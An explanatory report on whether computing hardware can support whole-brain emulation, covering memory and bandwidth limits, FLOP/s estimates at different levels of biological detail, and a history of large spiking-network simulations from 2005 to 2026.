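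Links between chips have improved more slowly still. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Amir Gholami and colleagues estimated that over two decades the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew threefold every two years (doubling every 1.3 years), memory bandwidth 1.6-fold (every 3 years) and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold (every 4 years). At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about 60,000-fold in 20 years and link bandwidth only about 30-fold.

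Slow memory has little effect on some programs. Multiplying two large matrices uses each number many times once it is on the chip, and AI training consists largely of such multiplications. Brain simulation does far less arithmetic on the data it fetches. For each of the thousands of synapses that a spike reaches, the program fetches perhaps ten bytes and performs a single addition. An H100 can do about 20 ordinary 32-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it could do about 200 additions while fetching those ten bytes. Doubling its arithmetic speed would therefore not make the simulation faster.

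A program can store all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together and read them in one sweep, but the receiving neurons' input buffers are scattered across memory. GPUs fetch memory in blocks, so updating one four-byte number in a 32-byte block wastes most of the transfer. Each lookup also has a delay, called latency, before any data arrives. The industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports in *InferenceX Articles* that GPU memory bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each generation while latency "has not improved at all".

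When a simulated network is too large for one chip, many spikes have to cross slow links to reach neurons on other chips. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, ahead of processing power.

Supercomputers have improved much less on a test limited by memory access than on Linpack. Japan's Fugaku, which ranked first in 2020, scores 442 petaflop/s on Linpack and 16 on High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, which depends on fetching data from memory. LineShine scores five times as high on Linpack but only 1.4 times as high on the memory test. If the memory test is the better proxy for brain simulation, the best available machine improved by about 40% in six years, or a doubling every 13 years. The proxy is imperfect, since the test involves more regular patterns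 of memory access than spikes do and neither machine was built to simulate brains. Even so, forecasts based on Linpack are likely to be too optimistic.

Buying more chips gets around part of the problem, because every chip brings its own memory. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Those chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and prices spiked in early 2026.

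### Physical and economic limits

Physics sets a floor under the energy that computing needs. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The most efficient machine on the June 2026 TOP500 list, KAIROS in Toulouse, performs 73 billion operations per joule, so each operation costs about 1.4 × 10^-11 joules, nearly five billion times Landauer's minimum for one bit. A 64-bit operation erases many bits. Allowing a thousand of them still leaves room for a five-million-fold improvement, or 22 doublings. Epoch AI puts the doubling time of AI chips' energy efficiency at 2.7 years, and at that pace they would take 60 years to get there.

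Engineers will probably hit practical limits long before then, because thermal noise would swamp signals that weak, and moving data along wires uses much more energy than the logic does. Landauer's limit therefore rules out very few brain simulation forecasts for the next few decades.

Money and equipment are tighter constraints. A factory for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion, and one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. TSMC depends on a single supplier, ASML in the Netherlands, for the machines that print the finest features. Production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these firms expands. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025.

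Electricity is another constraint. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The original Colossus drew 280 megawatts in 2025, over 20 times as much as the largest AI supercomputer of 2019, and its owner had to bring in mobile generators because the local grid could not supply it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging and memory among the things holding data centres back. Such shortages usually ease as suppliers build more capacity, so they are better evidence of a delay than of a lasting limit on growth.

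### Can the rapid growth last?

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, a longtime advocate of whole-brain emulation, thinks the present pace may end soon. His *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024) reprints an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI developers are using up gains that can be made only once. Aschenbrenner expected single computing clusters to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about the most he thought companies could afford. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, about 2% a year. By then, chips would be fully specialised for AI and the easiest improvements in algorithms would already have been made. He predicted a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. Koene does not predict whether this will happen, but wrote that the answer would be apparent within a few years. He recommends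 work on whole-brain emulation as a hedge, because AI researchers may need ideas from the brain if scaling stalls before machines reach human-level intelligence.

The part about spending is hard to dispute. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. Six more doublings would take it to 90%. That would happen in eight years if spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year, so growth has to slow well before then. Epoch AI also projected that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

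The date is much less certain. In August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI used the example of the AI company Anthropic to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Builders plan several larger sites. Epoch AI expects the largest, Meta's Hyperion, to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. That would be more than three times the computing power of Colossus 2, but it implies a doubling time of about ten months, longer than the recent seven.

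Growth can also continue by means other than smaller transistors and larger budgets. Nvidia began joining two chips into one processor when its chips approached the largest size that printing equipment can handle. Better use of the same hardware also helps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Kurzweil would expect a new technology to take over as the current one levels off, but we can't predict from past transitions when the next will come, and keeping up the pace already takes a growing research effort.

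If spending levels off and nothing replaces it as a source of growth, the computing power a dollar buys will probably keep doubling about every two years, somewhat faster for AI and more slowly for programs limited by memory access. Brain simulation might still get its own one-time jump from chips that keep memory beside the processors and handle spikes directly. But AI got its specialised chips because there was a very large market for them, and brain simulation has no comparable market.

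## How much computing does a brain simulation need?

Estimates of the computing needed to simulate a human brain in real time range from about 10^15 FLOP/s to more than 10^30. If computing power doubles every two years, growing from 10^15 to 10^30 takes about a century. The estimates differ so much mostly because they describe different simulations. Some forecasters estimate the computing needed to match the brain's abilities. Others estimate the computing needed to copy its parts, and they disagree about how small those parts have to be.

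### Multiplying it out

Estimates for copying the parts usually multiply four numbers:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × updates per second × operations per update.

Take a human brain made of point neurons. It has 86 billion neurons with about 2,000 synapses each, or 170 trillion synapses in all. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the program updates each synapse 10,000 times a second. Suppose an update takes five operations, enough to make the current at the synapse rise and fade. The simulation then needs

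(8.6 × 10^10) × 2,000 × 10,000 × 5 ≈ 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The neurons add almost nothing to this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one neuron with the leaky integrate-and-fire model takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion neurons need at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The same survey has two reference scenarios. The simpler one uses point neurons like these. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley currents, and the synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. A neuron now needs about 345 operations per time step and a synapse about 8:

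neurons: (8.6 × 10^10) × 10,000 × 345 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: (1.7 × 10^14) × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Moving from point neurons to five compartments raises the total by only about 60%, and nearly all of the increase comes from modeling synapses better. Five compartments per neuron is modest, however, and with 500, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than the synapses. The scenario also leaves out neuromodulators, glia (non-neuronal cells), and long-term learning, so the simulated brain could not form new memories.

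The inputs to this calculation are rough. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, put the number of synapses in a human brain at 10^15, six times the number used here. Sandberg and Bostrom assume one-millisecond time steps for spiking networks, which cuts the computation tenfold. If computing power doubles every two years, each of these differences equals five to seven years of growth.

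### Matching abilities or copying parts

Kurzweil's estimate depends on the purpose of the simulation. For reproducing what brain regions do, without copying their neurons, he estimates 10^16 operations per second. He based this on scaling up working models of small regions. For example, software that locates sounds about as well as a person needs roughly 10^11 operations per second, and the brain regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which suggests 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum suggested 10^15. Kurzweil chose the higher figure of 10^16 to allow a margin.

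He thought a simulation that copied a particular person's mind might have to include individual neurons and their parts. He assumed 10^14 connections, each able to pass a signal every five milliseconds, and allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for the complicated behaviour of dendrites. That comes to about 10^19 calculations per second.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* It estimates only how fast a computer must be to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

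| Estimate | What the computer reproduces | Main assumptions | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | The brain's abilities | Someone finds the right software | 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, by function | What each brain region does | Small regions scale up to the whole | 10^16 |
| Schons | Every neuron, in its simplest form | All synapses present | 10^19 |
| Kurzweil, by neuron | Neurons and their parts | 10^14 connections, 1,000 calculations per signal | 10^19 |
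| Zanichelli and colleagues, complex scenario | Every neuron, with five compartments | 170 trillion synapses, updated every 0.1 ms | 1.4 × 10^19 |

Carlsmith's figure is 14,000 times lower than the one for five-compartment neurons, a difference of about 27 years at a two-year doubling time. Forecasts of brain simulation based on a figure meant for AI will therefore be decades too early. The three estimates near 10^19 agree partly by luck. Kurzweil assumes far fewer updates per second than Zanichelli and colleagues but far more computation per update, and the two differences nearly cancel.

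### Computing only when a neuron fires

A program can avoid most of this arithmetic. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second on average, so in a program that takes 10,000 steps a second, over 99.9% of synapse updates have no new spike to process. Between spikes, the state of a synapse in this scenario decays along a known curve, so the program can skip the synapse until the next spike and then calculate its state from the time elapsed. Programmers call this event-driven simulation.

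One such calculation takes about 100 operations, compared with 8 for an ordinary step, but the program performs it once a second instead of 10,000 times. At one spike per second, the synapses need

(1.7 × 10^14) × 1 × 100 ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s,

about 800 times less than before. The same trick works badly for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons because their voltages change continuously, so the neurons still need 3 × 10^17. The total falls to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a 44-fold saving, and neurons now take up 95% of it.

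The program also has to keep track of events, pass spikes between chips and apply rules for long-term learning, so a realistic range is 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The overhead of running across thousands of chips is the least certain part of this estimate, because the published benchmarks of this method cover networks on a single GPU. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect a saving of a couple of orders of magnitude, but warn that the saving shrinks in densely connected networks that fire often.

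The saving is even larger for point neurons. If their synapses need no computation between spikes, simulating the whole brain takes about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 2,000 times less than in the first calculation. The usual simulators of point neurons already work this way. A five-compartment model, which needed 1.6 times as much computing as a point-neuron model in the first calculation, now needs about 75 times as much, a difference equal to 12 years of growth in computing power.

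### Memory sets the size of the machine

A simulated synapse takes up memory whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). The extra variables for long-term learning roughly double that, to 5 petabytes, and storing some of the numbers in 16 bits reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 chips, while the arithmetic needs only about 5,000. Lower estimates of 10,000 or 20,000 chips assume that the modeller can leave out the weakest synapses, perhaps more than half of the total. This may be possible because synapse strengths are very uneven, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work without them.

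The chips also have to read their memory fast enough. A program that updates every synapse at every step must read 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second, so the program would need nine million of them, eight times the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre. An event-driven program accesses each synapse only about once a second, which cuts the traffic to roughly 11 petabytes a second. But scattered lookups use only 10–30% of a chip's bandwidth, so the program still needs 12,000 to 36,000 chips, about as many as storage does. If the neurons fired three times a second instead of once, bandwidth would require more chips than storage.

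Schons gives a similar number, 20,000 GPUs, for simulating a human brain with the simplest neurons. These need about as many GPUs as five-compartment neurons partly because most of the memory goes to synapses, and both models have the same number of synapses. Schons allows 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, or 50 to 150 gigabytes per GPU.

The other reason is that the two calculations treat arithmetic differently. Schons allows about 10^19 FLOP/s, enough for a program that updates every synapse at every step, or 5 × 10^14 for each of 20,000 GPUs. An H100 reaches such speeds only with its matrix units, which hardly help a brain simulation. With its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same work would take 150,000 chips. So 20,000 GPUs is a reasonable estimate of the number needed for memory, but they would be fast enough only if the program were event-driven.

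Machines of this size already exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the American supercomputer El Capitan has 1.74 exaflop/s and over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough in theory for the event-driven five-compartment model. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be a more serious problem than memory. Event-driven programs have since made speed the easier problem, because they reduce the arithmetic but not the storage needed.

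### The 2008 roadmap, level by level

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain at each level of detail, then worked out when computers would have that much. They gave one date based on the growth of supercomputers and a later one based on ordinary computers. The last column here gives the wait calculated from their FLOP/s figures, using the waiting-time formula with a two-year doubling time.

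| Level | Items to update | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) | Date, super-computers | Date, ordinary computers | Years after level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | 10^15 synapses | 10^18 | 8 | 2019 | 2042 | – |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 10 | 2033 | 2068 | 27 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^25 | 1,000 | 2044 | 2087 | 47 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 10^26 | 10,000 | 2048 | 2093 | 53 |
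| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^27 | 10^5 | 2052 | 2100 | 60 |
| 9. Positions of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 10^30 | 10^6 | 2063 | 2119 | 80 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^11 | 2111 | 2201 | 166 |

The often-quoted dates of 2019, 2033 and 2044 are for hardware only, and they need some corrections. At level 4, the roadmap's inputs are 10^15 synapses, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19, but the roadmap prints 10^18. The supercomputer dates follow from the full speed of Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, which cost about $100 million, but the roadmap presents them as dates for a $1 million machine. By the roadmap's price formula, $1 million would buy the required speeds in about 2026, 2041 and 2052.

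A third slip concerns storage. Sandberg and Bostrom list an older estimate of 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the top of the range. But the assumptions printed beside it, 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, multiply to only 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes.

The growth rate is a larger problem. Sandberg and Bostrom expected supercomputers to become ten times faster every 3.7 years, which means doubling in speed every 1.1 years. A machine first passed 10^18 FLOP/s on the Linpack test in 2022, three years later than they predicted. If the fastest machine now doubles its speed every two years from LineShine's 2.2 × 10^18, it will reach 10^22 around 2050 and 10^25 around 2070. At that slower rate, level 5 would come nearly two decades later than they predicted, and level 6 more than two decades later.

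Estimates can also differ widely within a level. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives a figure of 10^22 for electrophysiology, with 10,000 compartments per neuron. The five-compartment scenario belongs to the same level but needs only 1.4 × 10^19, even when the program updates every synapse at every step. The 700-fold difference equals 19 years of growth in computing power, so a forecast that specifies only the level leaves the date uncertain by about two decades.

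Some of these steps are smaller when measured in memory. Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000 but raises the memory only from 8 to 10 petabytes. If memory is the machine's limit, adding compartments makes little difference, and the big jump comes at level 6, where the model starts to track chemistry and memory rises a hundredfold.

### Which level of detail is enough?

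Nobody knows how much computing a brain simulation needs. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, the experts roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The arithmetic alone differs by a factor of 10^7 between levels 4 and 6, which is 47 years of growth in computing power at a two-year doubling time.

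Sandberg and Bostrom add that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because modellers won't yet know what they can safely leave out. The first successful emulation could therefore need the most computing power, so forecasts based on the least demanding model that might work may be too early.

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that models of the brain wrongly treat it as purely electrical. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds. Many of these proteins act as switches, which the cell flips by attaching a phosphate group, and one enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage. A neuron can therefore process its inputs in ways that a simple threshold unit can't. Chemistry also changes the timing of signals. Fast synapses act within two milliseconds, while slow ones start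 a chain of reactions whose effects last for seconds. Hormones reach cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them.

Sandberg and Bostrom list this argument as an estimate of 10^23 FLOP/s, based on 10^17 protein molecules in the brain and a million operations per protein per second. But a billion proteins in each of 10^11 neurons makes 10^20 proteins, which raises the estimate to 10^26 FLOP/s, the same as the roadmap's figure for level 7.

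Thagard makes a good case that molecules affect what neurons compute. That doesn't mean a simulation must track each molecule, and Thagard doesn't claim it does. He compares models to maps. A map for hiking in the Alps needs more detail than one showing that Italy is south of Switzerland. A model of how a drug changes mood probably needs to include the chemistry, but a model of a reflex may not.

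A chart by Wang and Aimone, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, shows how many operations it takes to simulate one second of brain activity, first as the network grows to human size and then as the modeller adds learning, realistic dendrites and synapses that transmit at random. The number keeps rising after the network reaches full size, on a scale that runs to 10^27. Wang and Aimone expect that neurons may eventually need more computation than synapses, as they already do in the event-driven calculation. However, they say they can "only speculate" about how fast the requirements will rise, so the chart is better evidence that detail adds computation than of how much it adds.

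They also judge that today's largest supercomputers are "in the ballpark" of what it takes to model every synapse with simple neurons. They base this on a 2024 simulation that used about a tenth of the power of an exaflop/s machine for what they count as roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses. But that simulation ran 120 times slower than a brain, according to Schons, so it does not show that such a machine could run the full model in real time. Wang and Aimone would like simulations that run much faster than real time for the many neurological conditions that develop over weeks or months. Simulating a month in a day takes 30 times real-time speed, or another ten years of growth, even if the program can use the extra power.

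Scale separation may hold, so that a coarser model captures everything that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest two possible cut-offs for the level of detail. The model could use a short formula for how a synapse responds instead of simulating its detailed chemistry, or it could track average concentrations instead of individual molecules.

Slow chemistry may also take little computing to simulate. The roadmap's figure for level 6 assumes that the program updates 10^18 concentrations 10,000 times a second. If most of them change over seconds, as in Thagard's slow synapses, ten updates a second might be enough. That would cut the requirement from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP/s, which growth in computing power would reach 20 years sooner. The concentrations would still fill 1,000 petabytes of memory.

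Coarse models have some experimental support. In 2024, researchers built a model of the fruit fly brain from its real connectome and very simple neurons. Schons reports that when they gave it signals for the taste of sugar, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the simulated brain was silent during the test, and the model did not learn. Long-term learning depends on slow molecular changes inside cells, so a model can pass a test lasting a few seconds and still lack what it needs to behave like a fly for a day.

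Sandberg and Bostrom propose an experiment to find out how much detail a brain simulation needs. Researchers would build the most detailed model they can of a small piece of brain, remove one kind of detail at a time, and see when the model's behaviour changes. Faster computers would help directly, because the detailed model takes a lot of computing to run even if the detail turns out to be unnecessary. Computers are already fast enough for a small brain. A fruit fly has about 50 million synapses, so if computing and memory needs scale with synapse count, a fly model at level 6 needs about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 50 gigabytes of memory. LineShine is four times as fast as that, and the model would fit in the memory of one H100. Researchers still lack the measurements of a real fly's chemistry that such a model would need.

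## What have bigger computers achieved in brain simulation so far?

In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needed 50 days to simulate one second of activity in a network with as many neurons as a human brain. By 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai needed at most about two minutes. The models' realism has improved much more slowly than their speed. Every run at human scale has used point neurons, and no team had a map of the individual connections it was trying to reproduce.

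| Run | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Type of neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 27 processors | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | 4.3 million | Point | Random, within a general mammalian layout |
| IBM, 2009 | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 643 at one spike per second | Point | Cat anatomy |
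| IBM, 2012 | Sequoia, 1.6 million cores | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | Point, designed for a chip | Map of macaque brain regions |
| Cortical sheet, 2019 | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | about 350 | Point | Connection probabilities, mostly from mice |
| Fudan, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 | Point | Brain scans of one person |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 | Hundreds of compartments | Mouse brain databases |
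| Human brain scale, 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported | Point | Brain scans |

(A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.)

### From 27 processors to a "cat-scale" cortex

Izhikevich's cluster of ordinary processors had far too little memory to store almost 10^15 synapses, so his program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them, using a random-number generator that produced the same ones each time. Izhikevich wrote that one second of simulated activity could make no significant contribution to neuroscience, but he had wanted to learn what a simulation of that size would require.

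IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha simulated 8 million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's cortex, and then 58 million for a rat's. In November 2009 they announced a model that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that this model ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second fired by the average neuron. The paper also lists an average rate of 19 spikes per second, at which the model would run about 12,000 times slower than a brain.

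Some newspapers took this to mean that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, sent IBM's chief technology officer an open letter calling the announcement a scam. He wrote that the model was "light years away" from a cat's brain because its neurons were points with no branches or detailed ion channels, and that Izhikevich had already simulated 60 times as many such neurons. IBM stood by the work, which won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

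"Cat-scale" was accurate as a count of neurons and synapses. But a count is mainly a measure of how much memory a model fills. We can't infer from it whether the model works like a cat's cortex, and IBM had not tested that.

In 2012, IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, the most in the table and six times as many as a human brain has. The simulation tested the design of TrueNorth, a chip IBM was developing, which groups neurons in blocks of 256 and gives each neuron 256 synapses. IBM described this work more carefully than before, saying explicitly that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

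Japan's K computer simulated 1.9 billion neurons in 2013, taking about 41 minutes for each second of activity. Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019), in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, used the same machine for a more lifelike network. It had six layers and fifteen types of neuron, and neurons farther apart were less likely to be connected. The researchers took most of the figures from experiments on the mouse motor cortex and repeated the pattern over 1,073 square centimetres, roughly half the area of a human cortex.

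The network's average firing rate of about 4 spikes per second looked realistic, but nearly all the spikes came from inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of other neurons. The excitatory neurons, about three-quarters of the total, fired less than once in fifteen seconds, and two of the five excitatory types did not fire at all. In a living cortex, excitatory neurons carry most of the signals between regions. The run was meant to show that assigning neighbouring patches of cortex to neighbouring nodes greatly reduces the data the nodes have to exchange, and it did show this.

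### Human-sized networks wired from brain scans

The Fudan team based its model's wiring on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of one person, the paper's senior author. The scans divided the brain into three-millimetre cubes called voxels, and the average cortical voxel in the model contains 834,000 neurons. The team used one kind of scan to determine how many neurons to assign to each voxel. It used another, which tracks how water moves along bundles of nerve fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one voxel are to connect to those in another.

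The program then draws the individual connections at random to fit these estimates, so the model reproduces the approximate strength of one man's large fibre bundles but none of his individual synapses. Within a cortical voxel, it follows a standard layout of layers based on cat anatomy. Each neuron in the cortex receives 1,000 connections, and each neuron in the cerebellum receives 100. The model averages about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 2,000 in a human brain.

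Lu and colleagues report that one second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 spikes a second and 119 seconds at 30. The model advanced in steps of one millisecond, ten times as long as those on the K computer. Realistic wiring also slowed the program down. In a smaller test with 15 billion neurons, the simulation ran much faster when the team replaced the scanned connections with artificial ones that linked each voxel to only two others.

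Unlike the earlier record-setters, the Fudan team compared its model with a working brain. MRI can track blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. The team calculated the blood-oxygen signal its model would produce and adjusted the model's synapses until that signal followed the real one. In a task where the person judged what they saw, the correlation between the two signals was just over 0.65, so the model accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in the real signal. Wang and Aimone call this the first simulation of such size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task, though they say it can represent the brain only "in broad strokes".

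The match has little to do with the model's size. Lu and colleagues fitted a version with 200 million neurons, about one four-hundredth of the full model's total, to data from a real brain. They then drew the full model's synapse settings from the results.

The newest run, by Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026), was larger still, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses simulated on LineShine. The connections were again inferred from MRI. The researchers compared a normal version of the model with one meant to represent epilepsy. In plots of spikes from a sample of 5,638 neurons, firing in the epileptic version looked more clustered and less stable. They did not compare either version with recordings from patients, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and MRI signals.

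Researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre and their Italian partners are preparing a network the size of the human cortex for the supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the team had already demonstrated a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses there, but the team's own paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), describes this as a projection. The team ran its program on at most 1,024 GPUs of an Italian machine, Leonardo, with about 230 million neurons. For larger networks, they had four GPUs each build their own share as if thousands of others were building the rest. This method estimates the memory and time needed to construct the network, but doesn't simulate its activity.

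### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team used Fugaku to simulate far fewer neurons in far more detail. Each of the 9 million neurons in the simulated mouse cortex has the branching shape of a real cell and is divided into hundreds of compartments. The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied measurements of cell types and of the connections among 86 cortical regions.

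Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. But he also said that the model's connections cannot change with experience, that it leaves out neuromodulators, and that it represents sensory input only crudely. Adding these features, he said, would take much more data than anyone has. His Japanese counterpart, Tadashi Yamazaki, who believes "God is in the details", called the model "only the first step" in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

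Arkhipov thinks a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku at the same level of detail. But it has nearly 670 times as many neurons as the mouse model, so if running time grows in proportion, one second of activity would take about six hours to simulate. A human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons as the mouse model. Simulating it with the same detail and speed as the mouse model would take a machine 13 doublings more powerful than Fugaku, which would take 26 years if computing power doubles every two years.

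### Fifteen doublings in 19 years

Izhikevich and the Fudan team simulated similar numbers of neurons. Izhikevich's 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds, is about 36,000 times the 119 seconds of the slowest Fudan run. If the two results are read as a trend, speed doubled about 15 times in 19 years, or once every 15 months, which is about as fast as the best supercomputers improved before 2018.

Most of the gain came from buying more chips and simulating fewer synapses. The Fudan team used 520 times as many chips as Izhikevich, and its model had about a twentieth as many synapses. Removing both factors leaves

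36,000 / (520 × 21) ≈ 3.3.

Each chip therefore handled its synapses only about three times as fast as in 2005, or six times as fast in the 65-second run. Yet each Fudan GPU had a peak arithmetic speed of about 9 trillion operations per second, roughly 1,500 times that of a processor like Izhikevich's. Lu and colleagues found that their program spent its time on memory access and communication, which would explain why the faster arithmetic helped so little. The factor of three is rough, because the two models handled synapses differently and their neurons may have fired at different rates.

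Runs on large supercomputers make a better comparison. If we divide the number of synapses by the slowdown, IBM's 2012 run processed the equivalent of 89 billion synapses in real time, and the Fudan run between 400 and 740 billion. That is an improvement of 4.5 to 8 times in 12 years, or a doubling every four to five and a half years. The Fudan machine had about six times the peak speed of IBM's, so simulation performance grew roughly in line with the hardware. Over the same period, the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer grew about 100 times. Forecasts based on that speed assume that brain modellers will get the whole of the fastest machine, which they rarely do.

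The LineShine run also shows that High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, a memory-limited test, is a better basis for a forecaster's trend line than Linpack. The program sustained 24 petaflop/s, close to the machine's score of 22 on the memory test but only about a hundredth of its Linpack score. On Fugaku, the mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7 petaflop/s, also much nearer to the machine's score on the memory test than to its Linpack score. A low figure doesn't prove that a program is poor, because a simulation can do useful work with few arithmetic operations.

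### What improved besides size and speed

The wiring in simulations has become more realistic, moving from random connections to estimates based on animals and then to estimates based on a particular person's scans. Simulations with detailed neurons have reached the scale of a mouse's cortex. The Fudan team showed that researchers can fit a very large model to human data, though only at the resolution of an MRI scanner.

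The synapses in IBM's 2009 model learned by changing strength with activity, but those in the 2025 mouse cortex and the 2026 LineShine model stay fixed. Feng and colleagues left learning out because, they say, biologists know too little about it to set its parameters across a whole brain. Fixed synapses also save memory, because the program can regenerate them instead of storing them. It has to store synapses that learn, since their strengths depend on past activity. The LineShine team developed a way to regenerate synapses, much as Izhikevich had done, and in tests it cut memory use to 22% of the original.

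The Fudan and LineShine models have enough neurons to count as whole-brain models, but they meet none of the four requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation. The Fugaku model meets one requirement, that neurons have internal structure, but it covers about an eighth of a mouse's neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues also note that the field has no standard way to evaluate emulations. This helps explain why teams report neurons, synapses and petaflop/s, which are easy to count. A model can set records on all three measures even if its cells fire in a pattern that no living brain would produce.

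### The case for very large runs

Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, argues that size matters because "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". He and two colleagues gave a specific reason for building full-sized models in 2015, when they showed that modellers can give neurons fewer synapses and still keep their average firing rates realistic, but that beyond a certain point they can't also preserve the way neurons fire together. Researchers who study seizures or brain rhythms need to get that joint activity right. This argument supports realistic synapse counts as much as large numbers of neurons, so it is also an argument against models with only a few hundred synapses per neuron.

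Thomas Nowotny, who simulates neural networks at the University of Sussex, told *New Scientist* that researchers can now make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

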